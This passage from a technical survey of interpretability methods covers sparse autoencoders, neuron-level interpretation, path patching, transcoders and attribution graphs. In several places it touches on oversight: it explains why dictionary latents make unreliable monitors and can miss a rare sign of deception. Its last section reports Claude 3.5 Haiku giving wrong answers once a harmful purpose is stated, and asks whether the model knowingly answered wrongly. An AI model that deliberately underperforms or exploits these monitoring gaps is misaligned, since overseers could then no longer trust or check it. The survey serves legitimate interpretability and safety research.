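Their third example shows that high scores within a group can mislead. A variable for the language spoken in a city had a held-out IIA of only 14.3% in Llama-3.1-8B, while groups of mostly English-speaking or mostly Spanish-speaking cities scored around 98%. But swapping the language between two English-speaking cities shouldn't change anything, so an intervention with no effect would also score well. Li and colleagues rightly conclude that the subspace doesn't represent language in general. The method also can't detect a spurious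 match that works on every input, as a successful parasite feature does.

All of these safeguards assume that someone has proposed an algorithm to test. Proposing one is easy for two-digit addition, because people know how to add, but nobody could write down the steps by which a network predicts how a protein folds. In *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026) instead try to learn the algorithm from the network's activations. They assume that a few hidden factors carry all the influence of some neurons on others, and that each factor has neurons that affect it alone and neurons that it alone affects. Under these and some further assumptions, they prove that the factors form a causal abstraction and can be recovered up to simple changes of description. They checked the theory in simulations with a known answer and applied the method to a network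 trained on arithmetic, where they could judge the result only qualitatively.

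## Feature dictionaries: splitting activations into parts

A probe can only find a property that somebody has thought of and labelled. In their study of line breaks, Gurnee and colleagues made progress only once they had a feature dictionary, which is a list of features learned from the activations. Training a dictionary requires no labels, and researchers work out afterwards what each entry means.

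The method assumes that an activation is roughly a sum of a few directions from a much longer list:

h ≈ D z

The columns of the matrix D are the directions, and the entries of z, nearly all of them zero, give the amount of each. Barez and colleagues trace this idea to neuroscience and signal processing in the 1990s. When neuroscientists represented natural images as sparse sums of learned patterns, the patterns were surprisingly similar to those that cells in the primary visual cortex respond to.

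### The sparse autoencoder

Classical methods search for the best z separately for every h, which is too slow for the activations of a modern language model. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead trains an encoder to produce z in one step, and a decoder to rebuild the activation from it:

z = ReLU(W_in h + b_in)

ĥ = W_out z + b_out

Each entry of z belongs to one latent, and the matching column of W_out is that latent's direction. A dictionary usually has several times as many latents as the activation has dimensions. For example, a dictionary eight times as wide as a 4,096-dimensional activation has 32,768 latents.

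Training minimises the average of

|h - ĥ|² + λ (z_1 + z_2 + ...)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalises the size of the latents' activations, and a larger λ gives sparser codes. Penalising the number of active latents would be more natural, but gradient descent can't minimise that number directly because a small change in an activation usually leaves it the same. Researchers also fix the length of each decoder direction at 1. Otherwise the autoencoder could lower the penalty without changing the output, by halving every activation and doubling the length of every direction.

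The penalty has a side effect called shrinkage, which makes latent activations smaller than the true strengths of the features. Suppose a single feature is active with strength x, and a latent with activation z points exactly along it. The loss is (x - z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = x - λ/2. If λ is 0.4, the latent's activation is 0.8 for a feature of strength 1 and zero for any feature weaker than 0.2. Most of the main variants avoid this by controlling the number of active latents in another way.

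| Variant | Which latents are active | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | any with a positive encoder output | shrinkage |
| Gated | a separate gate decides, and another path sets the strength | much less shrinkage |
| JumpReLU | any above a threshold learned for that latent | very good reconstruction, but much tuning |
| Top-k | the k largest for each input, often 32 to 150 | no λ to tune |
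| Batch Top-k | the largest across a whole batch, k per input on average | more latents for complicated inputs |

Better reconstruction at the same sparsity doesn't reliably make a dictionary more useful, according to Barez and colleagues. Anthropic's researchers similarly warned in the Transformer Circuits Thread that the loss is an imperfect guide to the quality of the features, and that people still need to look at them. (A transcoder, which the next section covers, applies the same idea to a layer's computation.)

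### Three features in a plane

A small example shows why sparsity matters so much. A network has two dimensions in which to store three features, and places their directions 120 degrees apart:

w1 = (1, 0)

w2 = (-1/2, √3/2)

w3 = (-1/2, -√3/2)

The dot product of any two of these directions is -1/2. The encoder computes each feature's activation by projecting h onto that feature's direction and applying a ReLU.

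| Features active, each with strength 1 | Projections onto w1, w2, w3 | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, -0.5, -0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5, 0.5, -1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one feature active, the interference is negative and the ReLU removes all of it. With two active, each appears at half its true strength, and with three active, they cancel out completely. The code therefore works only if the features are rarely active together. If each is active independently on 1% of inputs, about 1% of the inputs with any active feature have more than one. That share rises to about 10% if each feature is active on 10% of inputs, and to 57% if each is active on half of them.

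The encoder causes some of this loss. The activation w1 + w2 also equals 2w1 + 2w2 + w3, because the three directions add up to zero, so the activation alone does not determine the strengths. But if strengths can't be negative, (1, 1, 0) has the smallest total of all the codes that fit, and a classical search would find it. The one-step encoder cannot find the smallest code for every pair of features, because it computes each strength as a single weighted sum followed by a ReLU. If h is written as (x, y), the strength of feature 1 is x + y/√3 when feature 2 is also active and x - y/√3 when feature 3 is, and these require different weights.

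Dictionaries can also succeed where there is no superposition, so their success is weak evidence for it. Suppose a network stores two features in two dimensions, at right angles to each other but rotated 45 degrees from the neurons. Both neurons then respond to both features, and a dictionary could find the two directions, but there is no superposition because there are as many dimensions as features. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes what neurons respond to from how many features the space has to hold.

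### Naming and testing latents

A new latent has a direction and a record of when it is active, but no name. To name it, researchers collect the passages that activate it most strongly and have a person or another language model describe what the passages have in common. They can test the description by using it to predict the latent's activations on new text.

A description that accurately predicts when a latent activates doesn't show that the network uses the latent. Barez and colleagues recommend three causal checks. For a latent described as "French text", ablating it should make the model worse at French (necessity), activating it alone should make the model write French (sufficiency), and neither intervention should affect much else (specificity).

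### What dictionaries have found in large models

In 2024, Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained dictionaries with up to 34 million latents on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model. One latent responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in photographs, although they had trained the dictionary only on text. When they held this latent's value far above its normal range, the model described itself as the bridge.

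Other latents responded to bugs in computer code, to flattery and to inner conflict. The latents closest in direction to the inner-conflict latent responded to relationship breakups, conflicting allegiances and the phrase "catch-22". Researchers would be very unlikely to assemble a labelled dataset for that combination. *I am the Golden Gate Bridge*, a commentary on the work, stresses the ability to find features researchers did not expect as an advantage over linear probes. It also notes that the compute-intensive training happens only once per model, and that looking for any particular feature afterwards takes little compute.

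Dictionaries also recover features that researchers already knew how to find. Saurez and colleagues report that SAEs trained without class labels learned latents aligned with the directions of the class names, such as "France". Agreement between two quite different methods is better evidence for a direction than either result alone, although both methods search only for directions.

### Splitting, absorption and unstable latents

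The size of a dictionary affects which features it appears to find. In a small dictionary, one latent might respond to the word "bank" in every sense. In a larger one, it may split usefully into latents for investment banks and river banks, or unhelpfully into several narrow detectors for the word itself. Researchers call this feature splitting, and it means that the number of features in a layer isn't obvious. Some latents may also go unused, and these dead latents make up 10–50% of a poorly tuned SAE.

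Absorption is harder to notice. Barez and colleagues give the example of a latent for words that start with S, which responds to most such words but not to "short", because a separate latent for "short" also encodes that the word starts with S. This lowers the sparsity penalty. Let p be the direction for "starts with S" and c the direction for "short". Suppose the two are orthogonal and both have strength 1 when "short" occurs.

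| Code for "short" | General latent | "Short" latent | Total activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Short" latent points along c | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| "Short" latent points along (p + c)/√2 | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

Both codes reconstruct p + c exactly, but the second has a lower penalty. In a Top-k dictionary, the second code uses one fewer of the k allowed latents, so the incentive is similar. The general latent's strongest examples would all start with S and would not show the exceptions. Researchers can find these by training a linear probe for the same property and looking for words where the probe detects the property but the latent is inactive. A latent with such exceptions is an unreliable monitor, even if its description is good.

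Retraining an SAE with a different random seed can produce a substantially different dictionary. Barez and colleagues report that often fewer than half of the latents stay the same, and that common, clear latents are more stable than rare ones. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose found that dictionaries of about 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their latents. One cause is that several sparse combinations can fit an activation about equally well when the directions are far from perpendicular. So if a latent is missing from one dictionary, that is weak evidence that the model lacks the feature. Differences between seeds can also exceed differences between SAE variants, and few published comparisons have accounted for this.

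### What the reconstruction leaves out

The part of an activation that an SAE fails to reconstruct may still matter to the model. To test this, researchers replace h with ĥ, run the later layers, and measure how much worse the model predicts the next token. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time into the residual stream usually made a model predict as poorly as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. That estimate was for a single layer, and studying a whole computation could require SAEs at many.

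Published scores often look much better than this because they compare the SAE with deleting the layer's activations altogether. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.0, which rises to 10.0 when one sets the activations to zero and to 2.4 with the reconstruction. The share of the loss recovered is

(10.0 - 2.4) / (10.0 - 2.0) = 95%.

But an increase in loss from 2.0 to 2.4 can be as large as the gap between a large model and a far smaller one. In reply to Bushnaq, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind agreed with the general point but noted that converting losses into amounts of computation is difficult because it requires the right scaling curve for the model.

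The squared-error term also influences which features go missing. Consider a feature that is active on a fraction p of inputs with strength x, at right angles to the others. Without a latent for it, the error is x² each time it is active. With one, the activation that minimises the loss is x - λ/2, as before, which leaves a smaller error and adds a penalty. Averaged over all inputs, the latent lowers the loss by

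p (x - λ/2)².

When λ is 0.4, a feature with strength 3 is worth 7.84p and one with strength 1 is worth 0.64p, about a twelfth as much at the same frequency. A feature that occurs a thousandth as often is worth a thousandth as much. With a limited number of latents, training will favour the features that account for the most variance, as principal components do. The formula doesn't depend on whether later layers use the feature. For example, training could use the latents for common punctuation features and leave out a rare sign of deception, even if the model's answer depended on that sign.

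### Readable latents in random networks

SAE latents can look meaningful even when the network has random weights and has learned nothing. Probes and some causal methods can also produce plausible explanations of such networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares these results to a 2009 brain-scanning study in which researchers showed a dead salmon photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found regions of the salmon's brain that appeared to respond to the people's emotions.

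A randomly initialised network still preserves a good deal of information about its input, as the probing experiments showed, and text has structure of its own. A latent that is active on the word "Tuesday" will get a clear description whether or not the network has learned to use that information. Readable descriptions are therefore poor evidence that a dictionary has found the parts of a learned computation. Méloux and colleagues argue that researchers should test findings against explicit alternative explanations and report their uncertainty, as they would for any other statistical estimate.

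### Dictionaries compared with probes

If dictionaries separate a network's features cleanly, their latents should make good inputs for a classifier. In 2025, Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 datasets. They included conditions that might favour dictionaries, such as few training examples, mislabelled data, and test data that differed from the training data. On some datasets, classifiers using SAE latents beat simple baselines that used the activations directly, but they did not do so consistently. Saurez and colleagues cite this as evidence that plain linear readouts are effective.

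Google DeepMind's interpretability team also reported disappointing results with SAEs in 2025. Ordinary linear probes detected harmful intent in users' prompts better than probes on a few SAE latents did, especially on unfamiliar kinds of prompt. The team then made SAE research a lower priority.

The information argument about probes makes these results less surprising. Latents can't add information to the activation, so they could only help by putting the existing information in a more convenient form, and any feature the SAE failed to reconstruct is harder or impossible to recover from them. A linear probe, by contrast, is trained on labels for the property being tested.

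Dictionaries are more useful when nobody knows what to look for. Barez and colleagues recommend them for exploration, and supervised methods for studying a known concept. This defence is reasonable, but it makes dictionaries harder to evaluate, because a benchmark with labels can only test for something already known. It also doesn't cover steering, where SAEs had seemed promising. *Methodological disaster zone*, a humorous page hosted by Stanford, mentions a benchmark called AxBench and a reply to it. Judging by their titles, the first reports that even simple baselines outperform SAEs at steering, and the second reports that SAEs can outperform simple baselines.

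Barez and colleagues (2026) describe a method that fine-tunes a language model together with its SAE while pushing the decoder's directions towards right angles with each other. This makes the decomposition of each activation unique and the features easier to recover reliably. Related work has largely preserved the model's performance on its tasks. But the resulting dictionary describes the fine-tuned model, so using it to explain the original model's behaviour would require evidence that the two still compute their answers in the same way.

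### Whether neurons need a dictionary at all

Most researchers turned to dictionaries because individual neurons seemed unreadable, but that judgement depended partly on which activations they examined. An MLP's output, like the residual stream, has no special coordinates. Inside the MLP, however, a nonlinear function acts on each neuron's value separately, so rotating the coordinates would change the computation.

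Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, compared these options on subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. They ranked units by their estimated effect on the model's preference for the right verb, kept the highest-ranked ones, and replaced the rest with their average activations. Using the neurons inside the MLP instead of its outputs reduced the number of units needed by a factor of about 100. With a better way of estimating the effects, about 200 neurons reproduced the preference almost perfectly, as well as SAE latents did. Neurons also leave no reconstruction error and need no extra training. However, the experiment covers only a simple grammatical task, and a small set of neurons could control the verb even if each also did several unrelated things in other contexts.

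The stronger claim is that most neurons can be interpreted individually. Nick Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues in his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field misread its original evidence for superposition. He had helped produce that evidence as one of Olah's co-authors on *Zoom In*. The best-known example was a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to both cats and cars. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Cammarata now thinks the neuron responds to a V shape that the two share. *Zoom In* also described a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons and get read back out later. According to Cammarata's essay, no later neuron reads that combination.

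Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with architectural improvements developed since the original, keeping the model's size and training data the same. The share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99–100%. Smaller versions had neurons for broader categories, such as one for all cars, instead of neurons that mixed unrelated things.

The figures for language models come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. A neuron's activation in this model is the product of two numbers and can be strongly positive or strongly negative, so the audits treated the two signs, or poles, separately. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main function, often with small related offshoots, about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

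A neuron's offshoots can be related even when they look unrelated. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls this recursive generalisation and thinks it explains most of the remaining polysemanticity. The idea makes the theory harder to test, because with enough ingenuity one can connect almost any two topics, and an auditor looking for a link will tend to find one. Watching the neuron develop during training, as Cammarata did in some cases, gives better evidence than a plausible story about the finished neuron.

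The essay describes itself as informal and as a working hypothesis. Cammarata says that the 90% figure appears only because early readers wanted a rough number, and that it depends on what counts as "one thing" and on how many weak activations the audit includes. For example, one neuron responds most strongly to the *Titanic*, but its weaker activations include other voyages and steam engines. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons, or 3.3 million poles, so the 2–4% that nobody yet understands, on the essay's own estimate, is still roughly 65,000 to 130,000 poles.

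### Tests of the neuron claim

A more formal companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), followed in November. It examines Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, called experts. Because this is a different model, the results do not directly confirm the 90% estimate.

They first removed the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations on each forward pass, which raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. They then traced which earlier neurons made a given neuron active and which later ones used its output, and grouped these patterns into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the others, but some were genuinely polysemantic.

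Finally, AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and another model used the descriptions to predict the neurons' behaviour. That model could tell passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Replacing an ablated neuron's activations with ones simulated from its description repaired 73% of the repairable damage where the neuron was strongly active. The descriptions also helped the agents write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

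The simulation result is the most impressive of these because simulation tests whether the description captures the information the model uses from the neuron. Distinguishing relevant passages from random text is much easier, since the description "ships" would do well even for a neuron that responded only to the *Titanic*.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) interprets neurons by what they output as well as by what activates them. Each neuron adds a fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to a password-cracking tool and to the Gospels, which seem unrelated, but it contributes the word "John" in both cases, since the tool is called John the Ripper. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled. However, facts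 were spread over many neurons, and many of those neurons usually had to be changed to make the model get a fact wrong.

The comparison in which dictionaries did badly also applies to readable neurons. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used neurons to detect harmful text without labelled examples. The neurons generally beat keyword and similarity searches but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labels. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as steering them with trained methods.

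### What critics dispute

Several researchers think the essay promises too much. Chris Potts of Stanford called it little more than a hunch, according to the news report on Goodfire's post. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work, and thinks the essay misleads the public about the state of the field. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) reports that Nanda found the essay interesting but doesn't think it significantly changes the overall outlook, and thinks it uses the word "readable" too loosely. Cammarata has agreed that some readers took the claims too far and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

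Other work had already reached less optimistic conclusions about neurons. *NeuronScope* (2026) argues that many neurons respond to several distinct and often unrelated patterns, and that giving each neuron a single description produces vague generalisations. The disagreement is partly about how to count a neuron's jobs. Shone and Dunlap's "John" neuron has unrelated inputs but a single output, so it could have one job or two.

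The most detailed test so far, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), concerns sparsity. It measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs per token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%, the same figure as in the companion paper. In every family of dense (non-mixture-of-experts) models, larger models needed more neurons but a smaller share of their total.

| Model family | Parameters, smallest to largest | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
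|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Some of the sparsity reported in the companion paper also comes from the counting method, which excludes a shared expert that processes every token and that Tigges and colleagues left intact. With that expert included, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%, according to inneratom-ai's calculations, although only 12% are needed if all the neurons are ranked together. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which sorts the tokens before they reach the neurons.

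Even if a model uses 286,000 neurons per token, each could still have a clear description, but a complete explanation of one token would be extremely long. A Top-k dictionary with 32 to 150 active latents per layer gives a much shorter list but leaves part of the activation unexplained. For a particular behaviour, such as choosing a verb, Arora and colleagues' results suggest that a short list of neurons may be enough.

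The two sides may also be right about different parts of the network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream, because it has far fewer dimensions to fit everything into, but not among MLP neurons, because superposition throughout the network would create too much interference. If this is right, dictionaries could still be necessary for the residual stream even if neurons can be read directly.

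Descriptions based on ordinary text may also be least reliable on unusual inputs, where they matter most. testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that an original aim of interpretability was to explain and anticipate unexpected behaviour, including behaviour in situations unlike the training data. A neuron could have one function across billions of ordinary tokens and another on a rare kind of prompt that no audit included. SAEs have the same problem because they also learn from a sample of text.

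As of late November 2026, critics had not tested the 90% estimate itself, although inneratom-ai was planning a labelling study. Such a study would be most informative if the judges agreed beforehand on what counts as one job and labelled both neurons and random directions without knowing which were which. Otherwise a high score could reflect how easily people and language models find a common theme in any list of passages.

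## Circuit analysis: tracing how a representation is computed and read

Circuit analysis tries to find out how a network computes each representation and which later parts of the network read it. Even a complete list of what the network's parts respond to would not show this. Researchers use two main methods. They intervene on the network's own heads and neurons to learn which connections matter, or they replace some layers with sparse substitutes whose interactions are easier to follow.

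### Patching one connection

Activation patching changes everything a component sends to the rest of the network. Path patching changes only what one component, the sender, sends to another, the receiver. In its basic form it goes like this:

1. Run the network on a source input and a target input, and record all activations.
2. Run the target again with the sender's activation from the source, hold the other components at their target values, and record the input that now reaches the receiver.
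3. Run the target once more, give the receiver that recorded input, and let everything after the receiver compute as usual.

In the toy network from the earlier sections, u1 = ReLU(a + b), u2 = ReLU(a + b - 1), and the output is u1 - 2*u2. The source has a = 1 and b = 1, and the target has a = 0 and b = 1.

| Neurons that receive the source's a | u1 | u2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 1 | 0 | 1 |
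| u1 only | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| u2 only | 1 | 1 | -1 |
| both | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Ordinary patching gives only the last row. Path patching shows that a raises the output by 1 through u1 and lowers it by 2 through u2. But path patching can also put the network in unnatural states. Here it produces outputs of 2 and -1, which the intact network never does.

### The indirect-object circuit

Kevin Wang and colleagues used path patching in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) to explain how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They worked backwards. They first looked for attention heads that directly affect the difference between the two names' scores, then for heads that affect those heads, and so on. In the order in which the model runs them, the main steps are:

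1. At the second "John", some heads attend to the first "John" and write a signal that this name has already occurred.
2. Other heads produce the same signal by a longer route. One group copies "John" to the token just after the first "John". Another group, called induction heads, looks for that token from the second "John".
3. At the last word, "to", a further group reads the signal and passes it on to the name movers.
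4. The name movers attend to the names in the sentence and copy the one they attend to. The signal turns them away from "John", so they copy "Mary".

The circuit also contains heads that lower the correct name's score, and the backup name movers involved in self-repair. Altogether it uses 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. A probe at the last word might find "Mary" or the signal about the repeated name, but it would not show that the model arrives at "Mary" by ruling out the name that occurs twice.

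Wang and colleagues also defined three tests of a circuit. Let M be the whole model and C the circuit. For any set S of model components, let F(S) be the average margin between the right and the wrong name after ablating everything outside S.

- **Faithfulness:** F(C) is close to F(M).
- **Completeness:** for every subset K of the circuit, F(C without K) is close to F(M without K). The circuit has to break in the same way as the model.
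- **Minimality:** for every component v in the circuit, there is some K for which removing v as well as K changes F(C without K) a lot.

A network that outputs max(p, q), where p and q are copies of the same bit, shows why one test isn't enough. A third component, n, has no effect on the output.

| Circuit | Faithful | Complete | Minimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | yes | no | yes |
| p, q | yes | yes | yes |
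| p, q, n | yes | yes | no |

The first circuit fails the completeness test because it stops working when we remove p, while the whole network still works because it has q. Removing q has no effect while p is present, so q meets the minimality requirement in the second circuit only because the definition lets us remove p first.

The 26 heads reproduced 87% of GPT-2's margin, but the circuit is not complete. Wang and colleagues searched for the subsets K that, when removed from both the circuit and the full model, produced the largest gap between their margins. For some subsets, the gap was most of the original margin.

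A figure such as 87% also depends on the kind of ablation researchers use to measure it. Joseph Miller and colleagues showed in 2024 that a circuit's score can change considerably depending on whether researchers ablate whole heads or single connections, and whether they replace activations with averages or with values from another prompt.

### Letting a program search

Finding those 26 heads by hand took a lot of work. In 2023 Arthur Conmy and colleagues automated the search with a program called ACDC. It goes through the connections from the output back to the input, replaces what each one carries with values from a different prompt, and deletes it if the output changes by less than a chosen amount. They tried it on GPT-2 small with sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the next two digits should be above 32. ACDC kept 68 of the model's roughly 32,000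 connections, and earlier researchers had already identified all 68 by hand.

Testing thousands of connections one at a time is too slow for large models. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes with each activation:

effect ≈ (source activation - target activation) × gradient

The estimate is exact if the output changes linearly with the value being replaced, but it can be badly wrong otherwise. In the toy network, u2 receives -1 on the input (0, 0). A small change to that value leaves u2 at zero, so the gradient and the estimated effect are both zero. But replacing the -1 with 1, the value u2 receives on (1, 1), would lower the output by 2. One remedy is to average the gradient over points between the two values. The gradient is 0 between -1 and 0 and -2 between 0 and 1, so the average is -1. Multiplying this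 by the change of 2 gives the correct effect, -2.

To compare such methods, Aaron Mueller and colleagues published a benchmark called MIB in 2025. It runs language models on name completion, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions, and scores circuits of many different sizes by

(F(C) - F(empty circuit)) / (F(M) - F(empty circuit)).

The benchmark reports both how high this ratio is and how close it is to 1, because a circuit can outperform its model. For example, leaving out the heads that lower the right name's score raises the margin. The best methods for finding circuits were gradient-based attribution and training a mask to decide which connections to keep. In a separate test of how well methods locate a particular variable, supervised distributed alignment search did best, and latents from sparse autoencoders did no better than neurons.

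### Replacing layers with transcoders

A circuit made of attention heads and MLPs is coarse, because each component may do many unrelated things. Researchers would rather trace connections between features, but this is awkward with sparse autoencoders. The path from a latent in one layer to a latent in the next passes through an MLP, where the effect of one input depends on all the others.

A transcoder gets round this by standing in for the MLP. It reads what the MLP reads and tries to produce what the MLP writes:

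MLP(x) ≈ f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + ... + b

Here f_1, f_2 and so on are the activations of the latents, nearly all of them zero, and d_1, d_2 and so on are their directions. A sparse autoencoder describes an activation by reconstructing it, while a transcoder describes how the model computes one activation from another.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained what they call cross-layer transcoders on an 18-layer language model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of the MLP there and at every later layer:

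latents at layer k = JumpReLU(E_k × residual stream at layer k)

estimated MLP output at layer l = the sum, over all layers k up to l, of D_kl × (latents at layer k)

In a cross-layer transcoder, the matrices E_k are the encoders and the matrices D_kl are the decoders. Using a cross-layer transcoder makes the circuits much simpler. If several MLPs in a row strengthen the same feature, separate transcoders tend to represent it several times, while a cross-layer transcoder can represent it with one latent.

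Training minimises the squared error over all layers plus a sparsity penalty, which for each latent is proportional to

tanh(c × length of its decoder × activation).

The tanh function levels off at 1, so the penalty for a very strong activation is barely larger than for a fairly strong one. This should shrink activations less than the penalty in a standard sparse autoencoder, which keeps growing with activation strength. The largest transcoders had 10 million latents for the 18-layer model and 30 million for Haiku.

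When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLPs in the 18-layer model with the largest transcoder, the most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of test prompts. They excluded easy prompts, on which the model was more than 80% confident, and those it got wrong. The match rate is still too low for explaining a particular output, and errors in early layers add to errors in later ones.

So for each prompt they build a "local replacement model". It adds back whatever error the transcoder made on that prompt, and it freezes two other nonlinear parts of the transformer, the attention weights and the factors that rescale the residual stream. Its output on that prompt is then identical to the original model's, by construction. The only nonlinear steps left are the latents' own activation functions, so the input to a latent t is a plain sum:

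input to t = a_1 w_1t + a_2 w_2t + ...

Each a is the activation of an earlier latent, and each w is the sum of all the linear paths from that latent to t. An attribution graph shows each term of this sum as an arrow. Its nodes are the active latents, the prompt's tokens, the transcoder's errors and the possible output tokens.

The local model may produce the same output as the original model through a different mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a curve at one point but diverges from it elsewhere. They therefore also intervened on latents' directions in the original model and checked whether later latents and the output changed as the graph predicted. The changes generally matched the predictions in direction and pattern, with some deviations.

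### Tracing an acronym

Ameisen and colleagues' main example is the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model completes with "DAG". The organisation is fictional, so the model can't have memorised the acronym.

About a hundred latents are active at each token position, and the full graph of even a short prompt can have millions of arrows. A pruning program keeps the nodes and arrows with the most influence on the output. It typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and loses a fifth of the explained behaviour. The pruned graph may still contain hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows, so the researchers group similar latents and follow the main paths by eye.

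In the simplified graph, a path starts at each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Latents for "Digital" activate latents that promote tokens with D as their first letter, and latents for "Analytics" and "Group" do the same for A as the second letter and G as the third. All three paths then lead to latents that promote "DAG". Each word also affects the output directly, through attention heads alone. Separate latents respond to being inside an acronym and to the N already in the prompt, and these also make "DAG" more likely.

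Almost nothing in the graph comes from "National". Ameisen and colleagues suspect that this word mainly affects where the model attends. The graph cannot show that effect because they froze the attention weights, so it includes the information that attention moves from one word to another but not why the model moved it.

Other researchers can now make such graphs for open models. The tools were complicated and scattered over several packages until Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) combined them in one library, *circuit-tracer*.

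### Two ways to add on a circle

A probe can find identical representations in two networks that go on to use them differently. The best-known case is modular addition, in which numbers wrap round as days of the week do. Small transformers trained on this task often place the numbers on circles. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how one such network uses them. It adds angles, like someone turning the hand of a clock. This requires multiplication, because

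cos(A + B) = cos A cos B - sin A sin B.

Later that year Ziqian Zhong and colleagues described another procedure in *The Clock and the Pizza*. Instead of adding the angles, the network averages the two points. Suppose we number the days from 0 to 6 and space them evenly round a circle. These are all the pairs that add up to 6:

| Pair | Angles | Direction of the midpoint | Distance from the centre |
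|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 154° and 154° | 154° | 1.00 |
| 2 and 4 | 103° and 206° | 154° | 0.62 |
| 1 and 5 | 51° and 257° | 334° | 0.22 |
| 0 and 6 | 0° and 309° | 334° | 0.90 |

The directions 154° and 334° are opposite, so all four midpoints lie on one line through the centre. Each of the seven possible sums has its own line, and the lines cut the circle like a pizza. The network then only needs to identify which line a midpoint is on. To do this it must treat opposite points alike, which it can do with absolute values, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(-x).

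Adding angles gives an equally strong signal for every pair of numbers, but averaging gives a weak one for 1 and 5, whose midpoint is close to the centre. A network can make up for this with a second circle on which consecutive numbers are two steps apart, so that the midpoint of 1 and 5 is 0.90 from the centre. Zhong and colleagues could therefore tell the procedures apart by checking whether the score of the right answer depended on the difference between the two numbers. They found averaging mainly in networks whose attention they had fixed to be uniform, and some networks seemed to run several procedures side by side.

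A linear probe for a number's position on the circle would do equally well on both kinds of network. But the two kinds may differ less than they first seemed to. Gabriela Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argued in 2025 that networks with uniform attention and those with learned attention end up with equivalent geometry and in effect run the same algorithm. Determining whether they do requires analyzing how the networks use the circular representation in later computation.

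### When a stated purpose changes the answer

Circuits can also explain why a model gives a wrong answer when a probe can find the right one. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 questions with two possible answers each, and it answered every question correctly. Accuracy fell to 48.1% when they added a sentence before each question suggesting that the user intended to use the answer to do harm.

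Researchers tested whether the harmful context had changed which answer the model treats as true by measuring a dictionary latent that normally responds to correct answers. The latent was still more active on the right option than on the wrong one in about 93% of cases. A probe would probably have distinguished the two options as well, and someone with only the probe result might conclude that the model knew the right answer and deliberately gave the wrong one.

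The model often selected the wrong letter early, rather than retrieving the right answer and switching at the last moment. If it had switched late, the attention heads that normally copy the letter of the right option should still have attended to it, but they often didn't.

Something was interfering with attention itself. A head's attention score is a dot product, so one can split it into parts. If the vector at the current position is x_1 v_1 + x_2 v_2 + ..., and the one at the earlier position is y_1 w_1 + y_2 w_2 + ..., then the score is

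the sum, over all i and j, of x_i y_j (Q v_i)·(K w_j),

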